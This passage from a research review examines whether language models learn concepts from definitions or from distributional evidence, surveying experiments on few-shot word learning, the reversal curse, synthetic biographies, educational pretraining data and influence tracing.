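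The 20 best contexts for each word averaged 0.47, higher than the whole corpus's score. Wang and colleagues needed the right answers to pick those 20, so this is a best case. They also picked contexts without the answers, by choosing those that usually go with similar things. Single contexts chosen this way scored 0.35, about the same as the whole corpus.

A single phrase can therefore be enough for a distributional learner if it is the right phrase, although such a learner was predicted to need many sentences and a definitional learner only one. The program was also better at inferring categories, which a definition would state, than any other kind of property. With the best contexts, it scored 0.62 on category properties such as "is clothing", 0.45 on functions and 0.34 on visual properties. However, the researchers had given the program the categories of hundreds of other things, so it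 only had to work out where a new word belonged. This is much like Yu and colleagues' program, which learned from Hearst patterns how to judge words that the patterns had missed.

### Definitions and examples in the same test

*CoLLEGe* (Teehan, Lake and Ren, 2024) comes closer to a direct comparison because it uses both kinds of evidence in the same test. Its program, also called CoLLEGe, takes a few sentences with the new word hidden, represents each as a list of numbers, and averages the lists. It then converts the average into an embedding that an existing language model, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, can use like any other word's. The program does not pass the sentences themselves to the language model. To train the program, the researchers gave it one sentence containing a word and rewarded embeddings that helped the language model predict another passage containing the same word.

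The main test used 44 fill-in-the-blank questions from a preparation book for the GRE, an American admissions exam for postgraduate study. In one question, the correct answer is "reticent", which describes a formerly boisterous pupil's surprising behaviour at a reunion. The researchers replaced every answer option with a new word, so the model had to rely on CoLLEGe's embeddings. Random guessing would score 8.1%, and the model scored 75% with the real words.

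| Example sentences | Sentences only | Sentences and a definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 42.7% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 44.5% | 49.3% |

Adding a definition raised the score every time, by 2.5 to 7.5 points. But it also gave the program more text, so the fairer comparison is with adding another example sentence. The program scored 42.5% with a definition and one example, and 40.5% with two examples. In the other two comparisons of this kind, it scored 4.1 and 0.7 points higher with the definition. One question is worth 2.3 points, and scores varied by several points depending on which example sentences the researchers used. So in this test, a definition helped about as much as one more example, or slightly more.

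The method may understate how useful definitions are, because it gives a definition the same weight as any other sentence and was trained mostly on web pages and books. No test used a definition alone. The example sentences may have been unusually helpful, because GPT-4 wrote them. When Teehan and colleagues prepared another test, they had to tell GPT-4 not to define the word or make its meaning obvious, because many of its sentences otherwise rephrased the definition.

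In that other test, the model had to write a definition from example sentences. It saw one sentence in which a creaking attic door gives people "the willies", with the word hidden, and defined the missing word as a feeling of unease caused by anxiety or fear. Other definitions matched only the general subject. After two sentences about an opera company, it wrote "a person who is skilled in the art of dancing".

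Putting the example sentences in LLaMA 2's prompt worked much worse than CoLLEGe on the GRE questions. LLaMA 2 scored between 14% and 22% with examples alone, and between 19% and 24% when the prompt also included a definition. These scores reflect the limits of a small model from 2023, which was given meaningless embeddings for the new words, more than the usefulness of definitions in prompts. Newer models are far better at learning new words from a prompt.

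### Naming a concept from its description

A reverse dictionary takes a description and returns the word. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this task to study what a model does with a definition. The prompt contains some descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ends with a new description and an arrow. For example, given "Earth's natural satellite", the model should continue with "moon".

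The descriptions covered 1,854 everyday objects. LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters gave the right word or a listed synonym 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. To check whether the model was only matching descriptions with words, Xu and colleagues included the description from the question among the examples with a wrong label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the right word.

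They then took the numbers that represent the concept inside the model at the final arrow and compared them with human judgements. The table includes two older kinds of embeddings. FastText learns one embedding per word from text, while sense vectors also use WordNet to separate a word's meanings.

| Comparison | LLaMA 3 70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
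| Agreement on which of three things is the odd one out | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

Guessing would match people's choice of the odd one out 33% of the time, and people disagree enough that no method could match them more than about 68% of the time. The model's representations also predicted people's ratings on 52 scales, such as how fast animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82. They matched people's judgements least well when those depended on colour or texture.

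These results show that a model can use a definition to retrieve a rich concept it has already learned. The word "moon" appeared countless times in LLaMA 3's training data, so the description only had to help the model find it. The model may also have memorised some of the definitions, since dictionaries are widely available online, but this can't explain everything, because the results were similar with newly written descriptions. In an earlier study, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters also found the right word for 74% of 200 descriptions that people had written, compared with 43% for an older system trained specifically for the task.

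In the earlier study, representations from the reverse dictionary task placed about 90% of objects in the right category across 15 models, compared with about 60% to 85% when the models repeated the object's name. A definition therefore brought out the category more clearly than the word itself. This may be because definitions tend to name a category, as in "a small very thin pancake" for a crêpe. But the models' representations of the description just before the arrow were also less accurate, so the improvement seems to depend partly on the task of finding the word.

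### Documents whose definitions are missing

To test what a definition adds, researchers need words whose meaning the model doesn't already know. *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, the November 2026 study in which a definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 70% to 97%, used three kinds of words in its invented vocabularies. The table shows how often two models answered incorrectly without the definition. Each question had four options, so random guesses would be wrong 75% of the time.

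| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

GPT-6-astra answered 87% of the questions about invented words correctly without being told what the words meant. It could presumably infer a good deal from how the questions used the words, though some wrong options may have been easy to rule out. The models had the most trouble with common words that were given new meanings. They had learned the usual meanings from a great deal of text, and often nothing indicated that those meanings didn't apply. In one real contract, for example, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, and someone reading another clause wouldn't guess that.

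The study also tested whether the improvement came from the definition's content. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its own explanation of each term without seeing the source, then answered with that explanation in the prompt. Its accuracy was only 71%, as the explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct answers wrong. With a paraphrase of the real definition, accuracy was 95%, nearly as high as with the original.

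Part of the jump to 97% may have occurred because the correct option often shared words with the definition. On 180 questions without this clue, accuracy still rose from 62% to 91% with the real definition and fell to 54% with the model's own explanation, so shared words don't seem to explain most of the effect.

Results were weaker for real contracts. Adding the definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%, correcting 163 of its 320 errors but introducing 83 new ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract that the model couldn't see, and some of the questions were faulty. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions from across the study's sources and judged 14 to be invalid or impossible to answer from the source. Most of the 27 had been chosen because other models had disagreed about the answer.

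### From the prompt to pretraining

A definition in the prompt remains available while the model answers, but the model may not use a definition from pretraining until billions of words later. That models can use definitions in prompts therefore doesn't show that they learn many concepts from definitions in pretraining.

A single definition often contains enough information for a model that already has a large vocabulary to answer nearly every question about a term. This rules out one objection to the definitional hypothesis, that a single definition contains too little information to be of much use. If models learn little from definitions in pretraining, it must be because definitions are too rare or because training doesn't make good use of them.

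The word2vec results show how much the second reason can matter. The same sentence about insulin was almost useless with normal settings but quite useful with larger steps. Language models are very different from word2vec, so they may retain more from one sentence, but only experiments that change a model's weights can show how much.

Models must also learn how to use definitions. Textbooks and contracts often define a term and then use it repeatedly, so a model that can apply the definition will be better at predicting the rest of the document. Pretraining on next-token prediction could therefore teach this skill through many different terms, even if the model retained little of any one definition. This would fit the difference between LLaMA 2's poor results with definitions and those of the 2026 models, although newer models have also had much more training in following instructions.

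## Training on stated definitions and on scattered evidence

Researchers can put a definition into a model's weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of new texts. They then ask the model about the term without including the definition in the prompt. They can do the same with scattered evidence, where no single text states what the term means. The best-known experiments of both kinds are from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old, but researchers have since repeated or explained several of them.

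### Invented names for famous people

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They then fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on two kinds of short text. One kind was a question with its answer, such as what xyz did (queen). The other was a definition, which consisted of a marker, the string and a real name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The marker was also a random string, so the model couldn't know in advance that it introduced a definition.

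The researchers used two markers, a reliable one for definitions that were always right and an unreliable one for definitions that were always wrong. The definition of "xyz" as Cleopatra had the reliable marker, so the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. If a definition with the unreliable marker defined "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc were true of somebody else.

Correct definitions helped the model answer new questions about the same strings. The questions never mentioned Cleopatra, so the model had to connect separate texts to benefit from the definitions. It did slightly worse with wrong definitions than with none, so it had absorbed some of the wrong ones too.

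In a second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new strings. All were correct, but the model learned more from those with the reliable marker. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this tendency, so it must have come from the first. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets it as an inference about which source is reliable. The effect was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name of xyz.

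The training loss treats a definition like any other sentence, but this experiment suggests that a model can come to learn more from some kinds of sentence than from others. Pretraining might have this effect for the opening sentences of encyclopaedia articles, though this is speculation, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data. They also can't explain why, when they asked for names, the model did better on definitions with a third marker, which was absent from its earlier training, than on those with the reliable marker.

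The effect also appeared in other models, including LLaMA 2 7B, and was stronger in larger versions of Pythia. But it depended on word order. When the definition put the real name before the string, as in "Cleopatra xyz", the model did very poorly at naming the person.

### The reversal curse

A full definition should work in both directions. Someone who reads that a raptor is a bird of prey can say what a raptor is and can supply the word "raptor" for a bird of prey. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that fine-tuned models can often answer only in the direction they were trained on.

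They invented celebrities and wrote sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 facts, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows how often GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly after training on these sentences.

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
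|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question described the film's director, the model gave "Daphne Barrington" no more probability than a random name. The 30 wordings didn't help because they all kept the same order, and adding facts about other celebrities in both orders didn't help either. The same models could reverse a fact easily if it was in the prompt.

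Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text stated these facts in each order.

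The reversal curse is a bigger problem for full definitions than for statements of category. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". The correct reversal of "an owl is a raptor" is "raptors include owls". A model needs only the forward direction to classify an owl, but it needs the reverse direction to find the word for a described thing. LLaMA 3 did this well in the reverse dictionary task, but with everyday words that had surely appeared in its training data in both orders.

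#### Explanations and remedies since 2023

The reversal curse still affects newer models that learn by next-token prediction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found reversal accuracy near zero for such models, including Gemma 3 4B. As remedies, they tried using a masked language model and showing a next-token model each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence.

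| Test | Masked language model | Next-token model with masked copies | Either, if the name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Both remedies work only if the model sometimes has to predict the name from the description, which is close to teaching it the reverse fact directly. The models' internal representation of a fact was still far from that of its reversal, so the researchers conclude that the models probably store the two as separate facts.

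Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, show that models can understand a relation and still fail when a question reverses the order of the names. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. After reading "A is the father of B", a model could often answer "Who is the son of A?", although the text never stated that B is A's son. With suitable training, accuracy exceeded 95%. That question uses a different relation but still goes from A to B, and accuracy fell sharply when the question went from B to A. Diffusion models, which don't have to generate text from left to right, did not have this problem.

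Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, partly remedied the reversal curse by adding sentences that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. A pretrained model with 1 billion parameters then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

They explain this using a one-layer model that stores its associations in a single table of weights, with a separate cell for each direction. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob fills the cell from Alice to Bob. The cell from Bob to Alice gets nothing, so the model can't tell Alice from any other possible wife. A simplified version with one couple shows what the extra sentences do:

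| | From Alice | From Bob |
|---|---|---|
| To Alice | 1 | x |
| To Bob | 1 | 1 |

The extra sentences require the two cells that lead from a person to the same person, and the fact about the husband requires the cell from Alice to Bob. Only x is free. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours tables whose singular values have a small sum. For x between 0 and 1, this sum is

√(x² − 2x + 5)

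which is 2.24 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. Filling the reverse cell therefore gives the smaller sum. Without the extra sentences, the smallest sum comes from leaving it empty. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which real models do only roughly.

Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash also failed to reverse facts about the invented celebrities. But it reversed facts more often than chance in their invented hierarchy of categories, where each fact was part of a larger body of knowledge. They suggest that if the text includes "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", the wings may give the model another way to infer that eagles are a type of bird. If so, the model learns from the attributes some of what it fails to learn from the statement of category.

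### A fact in one wording and in several

Even in the forward direction, a model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-type models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts in six sentences. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

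The researchers next fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the other half. The model had memorised nearly all the biographies, but its accuracy on the test questions depended on how many versions of each biography were in its training data.

| Versions of each biography | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
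| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to identify the facts from the model's internal state partway through a biography. When the model had been trained on only one version of each biography, the classifier could identify a person's employer just 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned that someone with Anya's birthday, home town and university works for Meta, and a question that contains only her name doesn't supply those clues. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, the classifier could identify nearly all the facts as soon as the model had processed the name.

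The birth date was a partial exception, with 33% correct answers after a single version, probably because it always came straight after the name. Definitions may have the same advantage, since "An owl is a raptor" puts the category right after the word and leaves little else for the model to associate it with. A fact in the fourth sentence of an encyclopaedia article lacks this advantage.

The results also suggest that repeating a definition helps a model much less than rewording it. When a person had only one biography, the models read it hundreds of times with little benefit. But not every term needs several wordings. When some people had varied biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about people who had only one. Varied definitions of common words might therefore make a model better at using the only definition of a rare word.

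Mixing questions into the training from the start also helped. Accuracy reached 86.6% with a single version of each biography, although questions made up 80% of the entries.

Later work supports the value of varied training text. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse the training sentences and draw further inferences from them. Fine-tuning on the enlarged text gave much better results, and often beat putting the original text in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect on learning relations when they trained models on descriptions of 10,000 invented families, varying the number of differently worded paragraphs about each one. They gave the models a new pair of people in the prompt, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and checked whether they continued with A. Models trained on one paragraph per family were right 13.5% of the time, compared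 with 95% for those trained on ten.

### An unnamed city and its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can work out what something is when no text identifies it. They gave five large cities code names. Paris, for example, might be "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these cities and known ones, such as the 16,900 km from City 50337 to Sydney. They left out every known city within 2,000 km of a coded city, so the model couldn't pick a near neighbour, and added small errors to the distances so it couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

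One distance isn't enough to locate a city, because many places are 16,900 km from Sydney. In principle, a second distance narrows the possibilities to about two points, and a third usually identifies the right one. The model had far more evidence, with 5,045 examples for each city.

When the researchers asked for the real name of a coded city, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had learned on multiple-choice questions about a common food in the city, where it gave the right answer a probability of 57% even when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The training text contained no questions of either kind, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

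In another task, the model learned to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. One of them divides by 3 and rounds down, so an input of 19 gives 6. From such examples alone, the model could write a definition of the function. It could also work backwards from an output to an input. The reversal curse may not apply here because the model could already invert simple functions. The model often failed on more complicated functions and did badly when it had to learn a mixture of two functions that had no name.

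A model's ability to state a definition is poor evidence that it learned the concept from one. A model that can explain that an owl is a nocturnal bird of prey may have read that sentence, or it may have put the description together from many sentences about owls.

This evidence is limited because the model already knew Paris well and only had to discover that City 50337 was another name for it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B. When they trained small adapters in every layer, the model learned the training task but could barely answer the new kinds of question. Adapting only one layer often worked better, as did leaving the model unchanged and learning a single list of numbers to add wherever the code name appeared.

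They suggest that the model already has the concept and that training creates a way to activate it. This fits the result, since a single list of numbers could hardly contain everything the model knows about Paris. But the list isn't simply the difference between the model's representations of "Paris" and the code name, and different training runs produced quite different lists.

The city experiment shows only that a model can recognise a known concept from scattered evidence. The study of bisder and ruper is still the better evidence that a model can build a new concept this way, because no model could have known its categories beforehand.

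Scattered evidence can also mislead. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and concluded that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. If the people in a text who live in Japan also speak Japanese, a model may correctly infer that another resident of Japan speaks it. If those people also own cats, the model may wrongly infer that the new resident owns one. Cimiano and colleagues had a similar problem when a basilica was paired with a hair dryer because the two words shared verbs. A definition avoids this kind of error by stating which attributes matter.

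### New words that a model can describe

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B a new word and trained only that word's embedding. They did this for seven concepts, with 2,100 training examples for each. Every example used a request like "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. For one concept the responses were all a single sentence long, and for others they were all flattering or all wrong, but no text explained what the word meant.

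They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples the word closed:

share of gap closed = (usual score − score with the word) / (usual score − score of the examples)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the one-sentence concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, shortening answers to about two sentences.

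The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. The model described one version of the word for wrong answers as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them into the request in place of the word and measuring the effect again. They tested one-word synonyms the same way.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
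| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma had learned these concepts purely from use, and its descriptions of them could often replace the words. As in the functions task, examples led to something close to a definition.

The 83% probably overstates how well Gemma could define the words, though. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into the final description. The questions contained the new word, so Gemma's answers may have displayed the behaviour they were supposed to describe. Gemini could then have based its description on the shortness of the answers, for instance, even if Gemma never described them as short. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something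 similar happened with "like".

The synonyms are less convincing still. They included "solitary" and "lone" for the frequent use of "like", and "small" and "tiny" for wrong answers. The researchers started both embeddings from the word "single", so these synonyms may reflect the starting point more than what the model learned. But some odd synonyms did work. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for its word for one-sentence answers, and asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length to 15.8 sentences, closing about 65% of the gap.

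Unlike owls and raptors, the concepts here are also ways of answering, so a model can display them as well as describe them. Gemma presumably understood flattery and brevity before it learned the new words. Hewitt notes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, that the conditions under which models can describe what they have learned are still an open question.

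### When a definition and the evidence disagree

The experiment with invented names for famous people also included cases where the two kinds of evidence conflicted. Under the unreliable marker, the definition of "abc" named one person, but the answers about abc were true of another. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked for the name of abc, the model never named the person the answers described.

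The comparison was uneven, so this result is weaker evidence for definitions than it appears. The definition contained the name that the question asked for, while the model had at most six answers from which to infer the alternative. The model that identified Paris had thousands of distances to work from and no competing false definition.

In a variation, the researchers paired the reliable marker with correct definitions only 95% of the time and the unreliable marker with wrong definitions only 95% of the time. The model learned wrong definitions with the usually reliable marker better than correct definitions with the usually unreliable one. The marker affected learning more than whether the definition agreed with the answers about the same string.

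In a fairer test, researchers would train a model on both distances that imply City 50337 is Paris and the sentence "City 50337 is Tokyo". They could vary the number of distances and the number of wordings of the false definition to measure how much scattered evidence it takes to outweigh a definition. They would need to ask about the city's food and country as well as its name, because a model might answer "Tokyo" when asked for the name but still describe Paris.

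## What encyclopaedic and textbook text adds to pretraining

Definitions might teach a model a great deal even if they make up a tiny share of its training text. Researchers can test this by varying the amount of explanatory text in the pretraining data. Most such experiments have aimed to get better models from the same amount of text, so they usually add or remove whole pages rather than individual sentences.

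### The share of encyclopaedic text

About three quarters of BERT's training text came from Wikipedia. The share is far smaller for recent models, though the absolute amount has hardly changed. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the training text of an open model, lists 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in a mix of 6 trillion, or 0.04%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 3.7 billion out of about 3.9 trillion, or 0.1%, for the previous version of the model.

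A model may not be trained on all the encyclopaedic text in its pretraining mix. *SwaFlow* (2026), which uses the Olmo 3 mix, calculates that training on 2 trillion tokens covers only 30% of the Wikipedia portion. The model would be trained on the rest only if other web pages had copied it.

Explanatory text also appears outside Wikipedia. Web pages make up 76% of the Olmo 3 mix. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web pages by topic and format, and classified 3.6% as "knowledge articles", meaning neutral, objective pages from a moderated platform like Wikipedia or a reputable publisher. If that proportion held for the web pages in Olmo 3, knowledge articles would be about 2.7% of the mix, nearly 70 times the Wikipedia portion. Removing Wikipedia alone would therefore be a weak test of what definitions contribute.

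### Web pages selected for educational value

The best-known experiment with explanatory text is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started from FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, and had the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Under the rating instructions, which don't mention definitions, a page earned its first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, its third for coherently introducing key concepts from school curricula, and its fourth for resembling a textbook chapter or a tutorial.

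The researchers then trained a small classifier to imitate these ratings and ran it on the whole collection. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

To measure the effect, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, the score rose from 33% with the unfiltered text to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. Guessing would score about 25%, so the margin over guessing grew from about 8 points to 12. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, about a ninth of the training. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

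So a model learns much more of what these tests cover from explanatory pages than from the same amount of ordinary web text. That doesn't show that definitions are responsible. Explanatory pages probably also have clearer prose and less clutter, and mention more attributes of the things they discuss. The rating instructions also favoured pages that resemble textbooks, and the tests resemble textbooks too. The researchers chose the cut-off partly for its results on knowledge tests.

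When Wettig and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models, FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Cleaner text should have improved that score too, so less clutter is probably not the main reason FineWeb-Edu helped.

The choice of topics clearly mattered. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. With FineWeb-Edu, perplexity fell from 12.7 to 10.2 for Wikipedia articles on biology and from 12.7 to 9.9 for those on mathematics and logic, but it rose from 11.3 to 14.7 for sport and recreation and from 14.4 to 18.1 for mass media. Wikipedia articles all have much the same form, so if the model had benefited mainly from encyclopaedic form, it should have predicted all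 of them better.

Wettig and colleagues tried to separate topic from format. They randomly selected web pages to match FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics, formats or both, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection.

| Training text | MMLU | Share of the gain | Average of nine tests | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 30.3% | – | 51.6% | – |
| Same topics as FineWeb-Edu | 32.5% | 55% | 52.4% | 29% |
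| Same formats | 32.8% | 63% | 52.5% | 33% |
| Same topics and formats | 33.2% | 73% | 53.8% | 84% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 34.3% | 100% | 54.2% | 100% |

Matching the formats alone produced more than half of the gain on MMLU, so a page's format seems to matter apart from its subject. But several formats changed at once, and another experiment suggests that encyclopaedic pages weren't the most useful. In that experiment, they trained 512 very small models on random mixes of formats and used the results to predict the best mix for MMLU.

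| Format | All web text | FineWeb-Edu | Predicted best mix for MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.8% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 16.8% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.4% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 6.0% |

The predicted mix has about six times the usual share of academic writing but less than twice the usual share of knowledge articles. This counts against the definitional hypothesis, because Brewster and colleagues expected research papers to contain the fewest statements of basic knowledge. The objection isn't strong, though, because MMLU includes advanced questions that an encyclopaedia might not cover, papers define their new terms, and Wettig and colleagues warn that their predictions are sensitive to noise.

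### The same facts in another form

A better comparison would keep the facts the same and change only how the text presents them. Some researchers now use language models to rewrite web pages for pretraining. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes one prompt that asks for the formal English of Wikipedia and another that turns the facts on a page into textbook-like passages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also describes rewriting in the style of Wikipedia, but this rewriting is meant to make the text denser in information, so it changes more than the form.

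*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) rephrases and reformats pages, using a model trained to stay faithful to the originals. Leaving out the reformatting lowered scores on world knowledge by 4.6%, while leaving out the rephrasing mainly lowered HellaSwag scores, by 4.0%. Organising the same facts more clearly therefore seems to help a model learn them. But a well-organised page may not contain a definition, and rewriting also helps by giving the model a second wording of each fact.

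Encyclopaedic style can also mislead the classifiers that select training text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information, and the scores rose with every classifier it tested. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was the least affected, which suggests that it selects pages more for content than for style.

One small study used dictionary entries directly. *Are BabyLMs Second Language Learners?* (2024) trained small models on data from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, and added an exercise in which the model had to produce a word's definition from an example sentence. The exercise made no discernible difference. This result doesn't show how the models would have done without the dictionary entries.

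### How often a fact appears

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have removed only Wikipedia or only textbooks from an otherwise unchanged corpus. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on 5.6 billion tokens of other public-domain and freely licensed text, then tested both on 7,731 facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. A fact counted only if the model got it right in three different wordings.

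The Wikipedia model scored 13.4% on the facts and the other model 3.6%. Most of this gap was due to coverage. For 3,221 of the facts, the two names appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia, and the same was true of only 601 in the other text. The Wikipedia model scored 20.5% on the facts its training text covered this well, and the other model scored 18.8% on those covered by its own. But the 601 facts were easier: GPT-2 medium, an older model, scored 39.6% on them and only 18.3% on the 3,221. Wikipedia may therefore have had some advantage besides coverage.

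Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, showed that a model's accuracy on factual questions depends strongly on how many training documents cover the fact. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

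They also checked 300 of these documents by hand, and only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. If that share is the same for rare and common facts, about three of every ten documents would give the answer. A large model could then learn a quarter of such facts from around three statements each, plus whatever it can infer from the other documents.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that previously had many relevant documents. But the deletion removed about 30% of the training text, including everything else those documents contained about Dante or Florence.

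Later studies confirm the importance of frequency. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model trained on FineWeb-Edu was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in at least 51 documents as when it appeared in one to five. *LMEnt* (2025) improves the counts by identifying which person or thing a passage mentions, where earlier studies often searched for matching words. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how well models recall scholarly references and found an S-shaped curve:

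recall = S(a · log(model size) + b · log(topic frequency) + c)

Model size and number of mentions together explained 60% of the variation among 16 models. The formula adds the two, so greater size can compensate for fewer mentions. A few definitions might therefore be enough to teach a large model something that a small one would not learn from them.

None of this shows that the documents need to state the fact. As with BioBERT's results on diseases, an effect of frequency is consistent with learning from either definitions or patterns of word use.

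### Tracing answers back to the training text

Another approach is to start from a model's answer and estimate which training passages contributed to it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text, a web collection called C4. Training on any passage pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called the gradient. If a passage pushes them in nearly the same direction as the correct answer would, it probably helped the model learn that answer. After some corrections to the gradients G, the score is

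influence = (G of passage · G of answer) / (|G of passage| × |G of answer|)

The researchers checked the scores by training the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged the increase over the top ten passages for each of 5,415 facts, and also ran a smaller search of only Wikipedia sentences.

| Passages used for the extra step | From Wikipedia sentences | From all of C4 |
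|---|---|---|
| Known to state the fact | 0.52 points | – |
| Found by matching words | 0.41 points | 0.83 points |
| Rated most influential | 0.90 points | 2.11 points |

For about half of the facts, none of the ten most influential passages in C4 stated the fact. Many of the passages that didn't state it shared a name with the question or contained the answer in another context. For example, the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have learned that people with this first name tend to be Ethiopian, which is a distributional inference.

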